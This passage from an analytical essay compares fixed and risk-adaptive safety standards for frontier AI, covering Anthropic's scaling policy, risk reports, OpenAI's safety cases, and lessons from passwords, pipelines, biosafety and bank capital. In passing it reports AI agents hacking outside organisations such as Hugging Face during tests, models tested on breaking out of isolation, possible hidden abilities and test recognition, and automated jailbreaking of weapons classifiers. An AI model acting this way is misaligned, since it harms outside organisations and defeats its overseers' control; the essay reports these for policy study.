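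The threshold for automated research has been harder to write. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. If better methods and more compute together normally multiply a model's effective training by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' growth in one.

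In July, Anthropic added that a constant or slowing overall pace would not count, however much AI had contributed to it. Suppose progress without AI tools would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, and the tools bring it back to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, but the model stays below the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. That makes sense for predicting an acceleration, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research before its model reaches the threshold.

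#### Risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all the models the company has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The timetable doesn't depend on launches, so Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

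For each threat model, a report must describe the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place, and the remaining risk. It must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also review its previous report and describe cases where its practice differed from what that report said.

The company's own experts write the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the result afterwards, and have to approve it only if an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

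The hospital example shows why this case needs extra care. If the developer raises its filter to 96.7%, attacks with its own model fall from 0.18 to 0.02 a year. But the filter now blocks about 19 people a year, and if half of them find another model without a filter, attacks on the hospitals fall only from 0.39 to about 0.31 a year. The developer could cite this smaller drop to argue that its better filter is hardly worth the trouble. Under Anthropic's policy, it would also have to publish the absolute risk, compare its safeguards with its competitors', and describe what it had done to encourage regulation.

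The August 2026 report suggests that these duties can lead a company to disclose unfavourable information about itself. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents with its own models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also disclosed that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for 11 months in some of its contractors' work, affecting 133 million exchanges, according to the news article *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders could reasonably have assumed that the classifiers were running everywhere, and the public learned of the gap from the company itself. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict.

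#### The roadmap

Work on safeguards that take a year to build must start before the next risk report, so Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated goals. It calls the goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as firm commitments. It may change them, although it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human help, starting with some cyberattacks. By the same date, it aimed to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It aimed to finish most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Holden Karnofsky had worried that the old policy drew attention away from this sort of unglamorous work, and in May the company delayed part of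 a more experimental project to make room for that work.

One measurable goal that Anthropic completed was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It built an automated attacker and ran it on eight of the programme's questions about biological weapons, against three generations of its classifiers. The attacker did better than the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and it took a day or two where they had taken weeks or months. This is a quick way to carry out the "check that they work" step, although Anthropic graded its own test and had not yet published the details.

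The other results are more mixed. One security project was a prototype meant to simulate, on a small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme protection, including physical security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built the prototype but mostly left out physical security in favour of other work, and still judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal's substance. It retired another goal, which was to keep its models in line with its published principles. Part of that goal was a check on samples of training data, which staff stopped running routinely because it found nothing that other reviews had missed. That decision is sensible if the check was good, but an outsider can't tell from this account whether it was.

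#### What stayed fixed

Part of Anthropic's standard is fixed. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used. Individual measures may change, but the overall protection may not become weaker. In the terms of the hospital example, Anthropic has fixed a minimum quality for the filter, not a maximum number of attacks. It says it can't guarantee how well its protections will work against future attackers. As attackers learn, a classifier as good as the original could therefore block a smaller share of attempts without breaking the promise.

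Some of Anthropic's other duties depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their overall protection, delaying development if necessary. If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up but need not delay. Anthropic might therefore have to delay a model under some competitive conditions but not others, even if the model's dangers are the same. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy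 v3*, calls the result a plan of action and not a set of commitments.

### Safety cases and risk reports

In the industry column of its table, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a danger is contained. This is close to asking for a safety case, in which a developer argues that a system meets a stated bar. In the risk reports that Anthropic itself must publish, it instead says how large it thinks the risk is, whether or not that risk is acceptable.

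Suppose the hospital developer's best evidence supports an estimate of 0.05 attacks a year. The developer cannot make a safety case for the limit of 0.02, so if the regulator requires one before release, it cannot release the model yet. It can still write a sound risk report giving that estimate. Its executives may then decide that the model's benefits justify the risk, and the report gives readers the information they need to disagree.

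Someone writing a safety case knows the conclusion in advance and may look harder for evidence that supports it. Someone writing a risk report has less reason to understate the risk, because a high estimate doesn't automatically stop anything, but for the same reason the report may have no effect.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the view that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. In a set of safety case sketches, Anthropic acknowledged that it is probably impossible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It hoped instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full argument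 of this kind could run to hundreds of pages.

Risk assessments and safety cases overlap in practice. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is built much like a safety case. Anthropic makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across most situations and that it has failed to notice. It supports this last claim with four separate arguments, which draw on evidence ranging from experience with earlier models to tests of the current ones. Anthropic claims only that its other safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if severe misalignment exists anyway. It also lists ways in which it could be wrong, for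 example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes. The section ends with an overall assessment of the risk, whereas a safety case would conclude that the system is safe enough.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, while a model is still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon reach the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the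 training, and investigations of misalignment incidents.

A safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents did during a test. But a safety case for continued training is harder to make, because it has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Tests of the current version provide only limited evidence about the model that a few more weeks of training will produce, so the developer has to rely more on containment that would hold even if the model turned out more capable or worse behaved than expected.

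OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that the model behaves well. It trains frontier models without live internet access and tests this isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on evidence that the model behaves well. The required safeguards thus change with the stage of development as well as with the threat.

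The November document is less definite about who decides. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions and a board committee may oversee them. Reviewers are a weaker check if the company can choose when to involve them.

Anthropic has also started to act before training begins. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and had delayed training from November to January to meet them. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei also called for a law requiring every frontier developer to assess its risks before training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and a regulator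 could block training, internal use or release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Developers would still choose their safeguards, but the regulator could overrule their judgement of how much risk to accept.

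## How risk assessments go wrong when safeguards depend on them

A risk-adaptive standard works only if the risk estimate is roughly right, whether a regulator or a chief executive decides how much risk is acceptable. The people making the estimate may lack good evidence or want a particular answer. They may count only the risk their own model adds to the risk everyone else already creates, or overlook the threat that matters.

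### Evidence too weak to settle the question

In the hospital example, the regulator tolerates 0.02 successful attacks a year. Suppose the developer knows only that an attempt made with its model's help has between a 1% and a 9% chance of success. With 20 attempts a year and a filter that blocks 90% of them, a 1% chance gives 0.02 successful attacks a year, exactly the limit, while a 9% chance gives 0.18. The model, filter and attackers are the same in both cases, so whether the developer appears to comply depends on which estimate it uses in its assessment.

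Even with many more tests, developers may not learn whether a risk is below a threshold. Suppose testers could stage 299 realistic attacks on copies of a hospital's network to find out whether the chance of success is above or below 1%. If every attack failed, they could be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%. If seven or more succeeded, they could be about equally confident that it was above 1%. With one to six successes, they could not be that confident either way, and if the true chance were exactly 1%, they would get such a result about nine times in ten. Even if the true chance were 0.5%, they would have only a 22% chance of seeing every attack fail.

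This is a small version of Holden Karnofsky's "grey zone". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he admits that when he helped design the first policies of this kind in 2023, he wrongly expected there to be a single threshold that a company would reach before its models posed serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He now thinks a company will believe its models are dangerous well before it can convince anyone else.

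The grey zone can be wide in biology. Models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but those tests can't show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. Most earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% in the other group. With groups of about 77 and 76, those rates correspond to four and five people, so one more success in the AI group would have made the results almost equal.

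The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but it had too few successes to measure smaller effects well. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success to about a fifth, nearly tripling them, or anything in between. In a later analysis that pooled the separate tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that wanted to report a low risk could cite the main result, and a critic could cite the top of the interval. The models were also more than half a year old when the results came out, and the risk report that would use those results is about newer models.

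Weak measurement also affects fixed standards that use capability thresholds. A plain filter rule avoids the problem only because the regulator has already guessed how much protection is enough. A risk-adaptive standard can deal with the uncertainty by making the developer assume the worst plausible figure. For the hospital developer, that means the 98.9% filter, which would protect the hospitals but probably refuse many more harmless requests. Anthropic took a similar approach when it gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but sets no general rule for what to assume when the evidence remains inconclusive.

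### The developer judges its own risk

Under most current standards, the developer estimates the risk, decides how much to tolerate and judges whether the result is acceptable. A developer that sets its own limit could raise it, but it could also get a convenient estimate without telling an obvious lie. Suppose an honest estimate for the hospital example is 20 attempts a year, a 3% chance of success and a filter that lets 10% through. That gives 0.06 attacks a year, three times the limit. Staff who want to launch might settle on 15 attempts, 2% and 6%. Someone could defend each figure, and none differs from the honest one by more than a factor of 1.7, but together they give 0.018 attacks a year, just under the limit.

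Commenters on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post, raised this concern in 2024, when the company published version 2.0 of the policy. One objected that the chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models, because holding them back might endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below a threshold. That narrows their role, but the incentive still applies, because rejecting the report could prevent a launch.

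Version 3.0 relies on the company's judgement even more. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed it for GovAI, complained that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the public reports. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. They also argued that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should campaign harder for regulation.

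But their final view was more favourable than their first reaction. They liked that the risk reports cover internal models and explain why the company decided to go ahead, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way at the time. The roadmap contained specific near-term goals, whereas under the old policy Anthropic had promised ASL-4 standards without defining them. The company had not lowered any existing protection, and it had promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards. These are real improvements, but they mostly affect what outsiders can see and don't change who decides whether the risk is acceptable.

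Anthropic has since changed the arrangement a little. In April 2026, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any risk report and veto the choice of reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose every omission from a public report, at least in general terms. It also narrowed access to the complete reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it did this because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing, but fewer employees can now check whether the public version is fair.

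Karnofsky's main reply to the problem of self-interest is that the new policy makes it easier to be honest, because a high risk estimate no longer triggers a pause. He also gives some evidence that publishing an assessment affects behaviour. After Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in a public report, staff considering changes to the filters often pointed out that they would have to explain the changes in the next update. This pressure did not prevent the 11-month gap in the bioweapons classifiers for some contractors' work, so it may do little about lapses that nobody discusses.

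thezvi passes on another commenter's point that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities that might trigger a pause, that is a bad sign for voluntary self-governance. Karnofsky's evidence that assessments come under pressure when a bad finding would hurt the company is also a reason to worry about a standard that depends on assessments for nearly everything. The new policy should weaken that pressure because it removes the largest penalty for bad findings. Some pressure will remain, because executives who read that a model is too dangerous to sell still have to decide whether to accept the report or launch the model.

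### Every developer measures itself against the others

A developer can also estimate its risk correctly and still reach a bad decision if it counts only marginal risk. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, sell equally capable models, each with a filter that blocks 90% of attempts to attack a hospital. Attackers try all three in turn, and a trick that fails on one may work on another. The chance of getting past at least one filter is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If there are 20 attackers a year, and each has a 3% chance of success once past a filter, there are about 20 × 3% × 27% = 0.16 successful attacks a year. Then C removes its filter to attract customers.

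| Step | Attacks a year afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies run filters | 0.16 | |
| C removes its filter | 0.60 | +0.44 |
| A removes its filter | 0.60 | 0 |
| B removes its filter | 0.60 | 0 |
| C alone restores its filter | 0.60 | 0 |
| A and B restore theirs too | 0.16 | −0.44 |

A rule based on marginal risk would have stopped company C from removing its filter, if C had followed one. The same rule allows A and B to remove theirs, since anyone they block can go to C. Once they have, C finds that restoring its own filter would prevent no attacks. These calculations are all correct, so no company sees a benefit from acting alone, even though they could reduce the attacks by acting together.

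The slide can happen even if the first company isn't reckless. If each company treats a 10% increase in the total as too small to matter, 14 such increases would raise the total from 0.16 attacks to about 0.6. The example assumes that every attacker would switch models. If some would not, A's filter still prevents attacks after C removes its own, and an honest calculation would show that A should keep it.

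The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause for cases like C's. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm what the other company has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. In the example, A could meet the condition about overall risk because its filter no longer prevents any attacks. The last condition would require A to keep some protection, but a filter that blocks 5% of attempts is more protective than none.

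Anthropic's clause has become broader. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. From 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to cross one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start by default from a high level of protection that it could lower if others were careless, but now starts from a lower level that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

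Anthropic's two duties to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold apply only if it has no close competitor, or if all its close competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. A single competitor that has such a model and can't show this therefore releases Anthropic from both duties, just as C's decision gives A and B a reason to remove their filters. Both duties also require good evidence about competitors, but Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, and often hard to know what their unreleased models can do.

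If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, it must explain why and get approval from the board and the Trust. These requirements apply only once Anthropic has concluded that the absolute risk across the industry is high, so a company that underestimated that risk would not have to meet them.

Karnofsky presents the competitor clauses as a statement of intentions and does not claim that they solve the coordination problem. He thinks a stricter promise, such as pausing unless Anthropic has evidence that its competitors are being careful, could commit the company to a large sacrifice that nobody considers wise. The clauses can also raise standards, because they require Anthropic to try to match a competitor's better safeguards. And because Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons has a fixed 2023 baseline, competitors' newer models can affect only how Anthropic responds to a dangerous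 model, not whether it counts as dangerous.

### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

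thezvi thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He does credit the company with admitting this in advance. Oliver Habryka compares the change to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then uses a clause allowing it to rewrite its privacy policy and shares them all. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, he quoted an earlier conversation with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy as clear about when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that he had been talking about what the text said, and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change the text. He added that such policies were meant to lead to regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

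Karnofsky replies that policies of this kind were never meant to make careful companies stop while others continued. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea allowed a developer to continue in some circumstances if others were rushing ahead, as long as it said openly that its work was no longer safe. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. But he thinks it was better to change the policy early and explain why than to wait until the company needed the escape clause, because waiting would have taught other developers to abandon their commitments as soon as those became inconvenient.

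He has not ruled out a pause by one company. He has a private document on the circumstances that might call for one, but he doubts he could define them well enough in advance to turn them into a commitment. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and would lose some of that credibility if it stopped and fell behind. Habryka has asked him to publish the document, which would at least let outsiders judge whether the circumstances could plausibly occur.

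Williams and Freund partly agree with each side. They think the escape clause made the old commitment conditional from the start, but that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought it was binding. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and later used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last, partly because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the public and governments, while a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the risk reports.

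Later events provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), by November the company had held back some models without any commitment forcing it to. It had postponed launches because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, and had restricted its own employees' use of another model while it improved its monitoring.

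These delays show that a company can act on a bad assessment without a binding rule. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a much larger loss. The latest delay was six weeks, though Anthropic said it might extend it, whereas Karnofsky had feared that the old policy could require a pause of years. Anthropic also chose the standard its safeguards had to meet. Johnson reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the company would not stand by while competitors overtook it, and that he favoured a new law letting a federal centre decide when a pause was warranted. In the example with three companies, such a law would also apply to C, so A and B could keep their filters without losing their customers.

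### A threat that nobody put on the list

An assessment can use good evidence and honest figures but cover the wrong threats. Anthropic's policy never had a formal threshold for hacking. The 2024 post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that version 2.0 described "Cyber Operations" as abilities that "require significant investigation". Version 2.0 did not tie these abilities to particular safeguards. The post also noted that Anthropic had replaced the goal of "containment" with "security". Containment was supposed to cover both the escape and the theft of models, though the old policy had required little protection against escape at ASL-3.

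In February 2026, Anthropic removed all references to cyber operations, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons from its policy. GovAI found no explanation in the policy and guessed that Anthropic no longer expected these risks to lead to a catastrophe. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The April and July 2026 versions of the policy did not restore cyber operations.

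Leaving out cyber operations was not obviously a mistake under the policy's own terms. The policy covers only the most severe harms, and breaking into three organisations falls far short of a global catastrophe. But it also covers misaligned models that could carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely, which could include some kinds of hacking. Anthropic did raise its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems, and it cited the danger of unauthorised hacking when it announced the delay in November, but it did both only after outsiders had suffered the break-ins.

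A fixed list of threats probably wouldn't have prevented these incidents. OpenAI's framework included cybersecurity as a formal category, and OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face. Such categories mainly concern people who use a model to hack, while these agents attacked on their own during a test. The EU's Code of Practice covers more, because the four risks that signatories must consider include both cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories can't drop either one when they rewrite their own policies, so Anthropic would have had to keep considering hacking and give reasons if it thought the danger was small.

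Even so, a company could analyse both risks carefully and then run a test on computers that it wrongly believes are cut off from the internet. A narrow fixed rule might work better here, such as requiring developers to prove before every hacking test that the model cannot reach outside systems. They would be more likely to notice a faulty setup and would not need to estimate how dangerous the model is.

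## What happened when other industries used fixed or risk-based rules

Frontier developers have had written safety standards only since 2023, which is too short a time to show how well either kind lasts. Other industries have longer records. Computer security, pipelines and laboratories all had fixed rules that experts later decided to loosen. Banks and the British air force relied on risk assessments that understated their risks.

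### Forced password changes

Many organisations make their staff choose a new password every few months, a practice that dates back at least to a 1985 US Defense Department guideline. Computers were then so slow that an attacker might need months to crack a password, so changing it monthly could make it useless before it was cracked. A change can also lock out someone who has learned a password without its owner noticing.

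In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) made what they believed was the first large measurement of how well password expiration works. They used records from the University of North Carolina, where everyone had to change passwords every three months. The passwords gave access to email and payroll details, so people had good reason to choose carefully. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character, and could not be reused within a year.

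The researchers received about 51,000 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts. They cracked about 31,000 of them and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they knew at least one password that the owner had later replaced. They then simulated an attacker who knows an old password and wants the new one. Their program made up to three small changes to the old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes the program should try first, then attacked the remaining fifth.

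An attacker who could test guesses freely on his own computer would have found the new password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. That share rose to 63% among accounts whose owners had made such small changes before. On a login page that allows only a few wrong guesses, he could have broken into 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average.

Choosing strong passwords didn't reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into five groups by estimated password strength, the program succeeded on 54% of the weakest group, 22% of the next, and 40–44% of each of the three strongest. They suggest that people who worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to invent another, though they did not test this.

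The 41% figure leaves out about 2,600 accounts for which the researchers had not cracked a usable old password. Counting all of those as failures would lower the program's success rate to about 31%. But a real attacker who had stolen an old password would not need to crack it, and could try more kinds of changes than the researchers did. At either rate, a forced change would have locked out most attackers who guessed in this way. Zhang and colleagues thought this benefit was too small to justify the annoyance. They had no comparable records from an organisation without forced changes, so they could not measure whether the rule also made people choose weaker passwords.

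An organisation that forces password changes could also reject new passwords that resemble old ones. Zhang and colleagues advised against this because their most successful search used combinations of up to three from 534 possible changes, and it would be hard to explain to users which passwords that excludes. They preferred to drop forced changes and perhaps ask users for one much longer password instead.

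In 2017, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many American organisations follow, reversed its position on regular password changes. Its publication SP 800-63B advised against them and required a change only when there was evidence that the password had been compromised. NIST explained, much as the researchers had, that people who have to change a password often just alter a number in the old one. By then the practice had lasted more than 30 years, including seven years after the North Carolina study. In 2025, NIST turned its advice into a prohibition.

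An AI law could create the same problem if it required developers to replace their misuse filters every 90 days. A developer could comply by retraining the filter on almost the same examples, and jailbreaks that beat the old filter might still work. It would also be harder to prove that the rule was failing. The password rule covered thousands of people at one university, while the filter rule would cover only a handful of companies, which might not share their records.

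### Pipeline security after the Colonial attack

In May 2021, criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account whose password had leaked. The company shut down the pipeline for several days, and many filling stations ran out of petrol. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had mostly relied on voluntary guidelines. In July, it ordered the operators of the most important pipelines to carry out a detailed list of security measures by set deadlines.

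Operators complained that many of the measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls pumps and valves. That equipment may run for years without stopping, and a routine software update can interrupt it. In July 2022, the TSA replaced the list with a directive that requires four results. An operator must be able to keep the pipeline running safely if attackers get into its office network, control who has access to critical systems, detect intruders, and repair known software flaws in good time. Each operator proposes its own measures in a plan that the TSA must approve, and then tests whether they work. David Pekoske, who led the agency, said that every company is different and that the new approach allowed for this.

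The agency wrote the 2021 list within weeks of an attack, for companies with very different equipment, so it fitted many of them badly from the start rather than becoming outdated later. The 2022 directive is only partly risk-adaptive, since its four required results stay the same whatever the current threat. The part on software flaws adapts the most. Operators rank repairs by risk and must prioritize flaws on a government list of those that attackers are already using, so their duties change whenever the government adds to the list.

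There is little evidence on which directive made pipelines safer, and nobody has published a comparison of break-ins under the two. The TSA and the industry both judged the second better, but operators would probably welcome more freedom whether or not it improved security. The first directive's detailed list may have been a sensible temporary measure, because the agency could issue it quickly, without first reviewing every operator's plan.

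The TSA's reason for changing its approach applies less to frontier developers, because there are fewer of them than pipeline operators and their work is more similar. Haste is a more directly relevant problem, since after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, a regulator might order a list of controls before learning how each developer runs its tests. Requiring developers to isolate hacking tests from outside systems would probably suit all of them, but requiring specific software to do it might not.

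### Laboratory biosafety levels

Anthropic's 2023 policy modeled its AI Safety Levels on the levels that American laboratories use when handling dangerous microbes. A level 1 laboratory needs little more than basic safe practices and a sink, while a level 4 laboratory has sealed rooms and suits with their own air supply. Older editions of the World Health Organization's laboratory biosafety manual used the same four levels, along with four "risk groups" that classify microbes by how dangerous they are.

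The WHO changed its approach in the fourth edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, published in December 2020. According to the manual, the old system had led people to believe that a microbe's risk group determined the level of laboratory it needed. The actual risk also depends on what staff do with the microbe and how competent they are. For example, the WHO's 2020 guidance on the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 allowed ordinary diagnostic tests on patient samples in a level 2 laboratory, but called for level 3 when staff grew the virus, because growing it produces much more of it.

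Under the new manual, a laboratory first identifies what could go wrong in a procedure, then estimates how likely an infection or escape is and how bad it would be. All laboratories follow a set of core requirements, such as good working practices and trained staff. If the assessment shows a higher risk, they add "heightened control measures" chosen for that risk. A small number of procedures with the most dangerous microbes need maximum containment. The manual therefore keeps a fixed minimum and a strict top category but leaves more room for judgement between them. One reason for this approach was cost. A poorer country may spend heavily on a high-level laboratory it cannot afford to maintain, when better training would protect its staff more.

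Experienced biosafety specialists reached these conclusions without comparing infection rates under the two systems. The manual is only advice, and American laboratories still use the four levels. If staff underestimate a procedure's danger, they may choose weaker protection than the old system would have given them.

Anthropic adopted its levels almost three years after the WHO had begun to move away from levels. Anthropic's had a similar weakness, because they tied safeguards mainly to what a model could do. The same model is more dangerous when it can run programs on the internet than when it can only answer questions, just as the same virus is more dangerous in a flask than in a swab. Anthropic's switch to risk reports in 2026 resembles the WHO's change, but Anthropic has less to base its judgements on. Biosafety officers can draw on decades of recorded laboratory infections, and a microbe's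 properties are fairly stable, whereas a developer may have to assess a model whose abilities changed last month. A developer may also have to give up a product launch to use stricter safeguards, which is seldom true of a laboratory that uses stricter containment for one procedure.

### Bank capital

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the owners bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The first international agreement on how much capital banks need, Basel I of 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed *risk weights*. A loan to a company generally had a weight of 100%, whether the company was solid or nearly bankrupt. Banks needed capital equal to 8% of their weighted assets, so a bank that lent €1 billion to companies needed €80 million. Critics soon objected that this encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies,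 which paid more interest but did not require more capital.

Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models instead. It estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. This risk-adaptive standard came with closer supervision than frontier developers have had. The bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors had to approve it. The bank also had to check the model every year and adjust it if actual defaults did not match its estimates.

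*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used German central bank records to test whether these estimates were accurate. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose to use their own models, but those 45 accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could use its default estimates to set its capital for some loans but not others, while reporting estimates for both. Two banks could also lend to the same company, one under each system. Both were estimating the chance that the company would default in the next year, so their estimates should have been about the same.

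For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22–29% lower when the estimates determined the bank's capital. An estimate of 0.38%, the median in the data, would fall to about 0.27–0.30%. The lower estimates reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%. They were also too low compared with the defaults that followed, while the same banks' other estimates did not have this bias. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

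The gap is unlikely to be bad luck, because it persisted every year until the data ended in 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery. Banks charged more interest on the loans in the model-based portfolios, which suggests they knew these were risky. The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital, which had more to gain from them, and under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the formula's inputs. Since banks had to start with models that performed well, the first portfolios to switch should have had the more accurate estimates.

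The bias was greater in loans that banks made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so there was no sign that banks had gone back and marked down the risks. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and suggest that banks had less reason to include bad news that nobody else could verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if a tester suspects that a model is hiding an ability but has no failed test as evidence. If the tester leaves the suspicion out of the risk report, the overall estimate can be too low even though every figure in it is reported honestly.

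The reform also helped the large banks increase their lending by about 9% compared with banks that stayed on the fixed weights, most of which were too small to afford the modelling. Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good, since the extra lending may have had benefits they did not measure.

#### Haldane's case for simple rules

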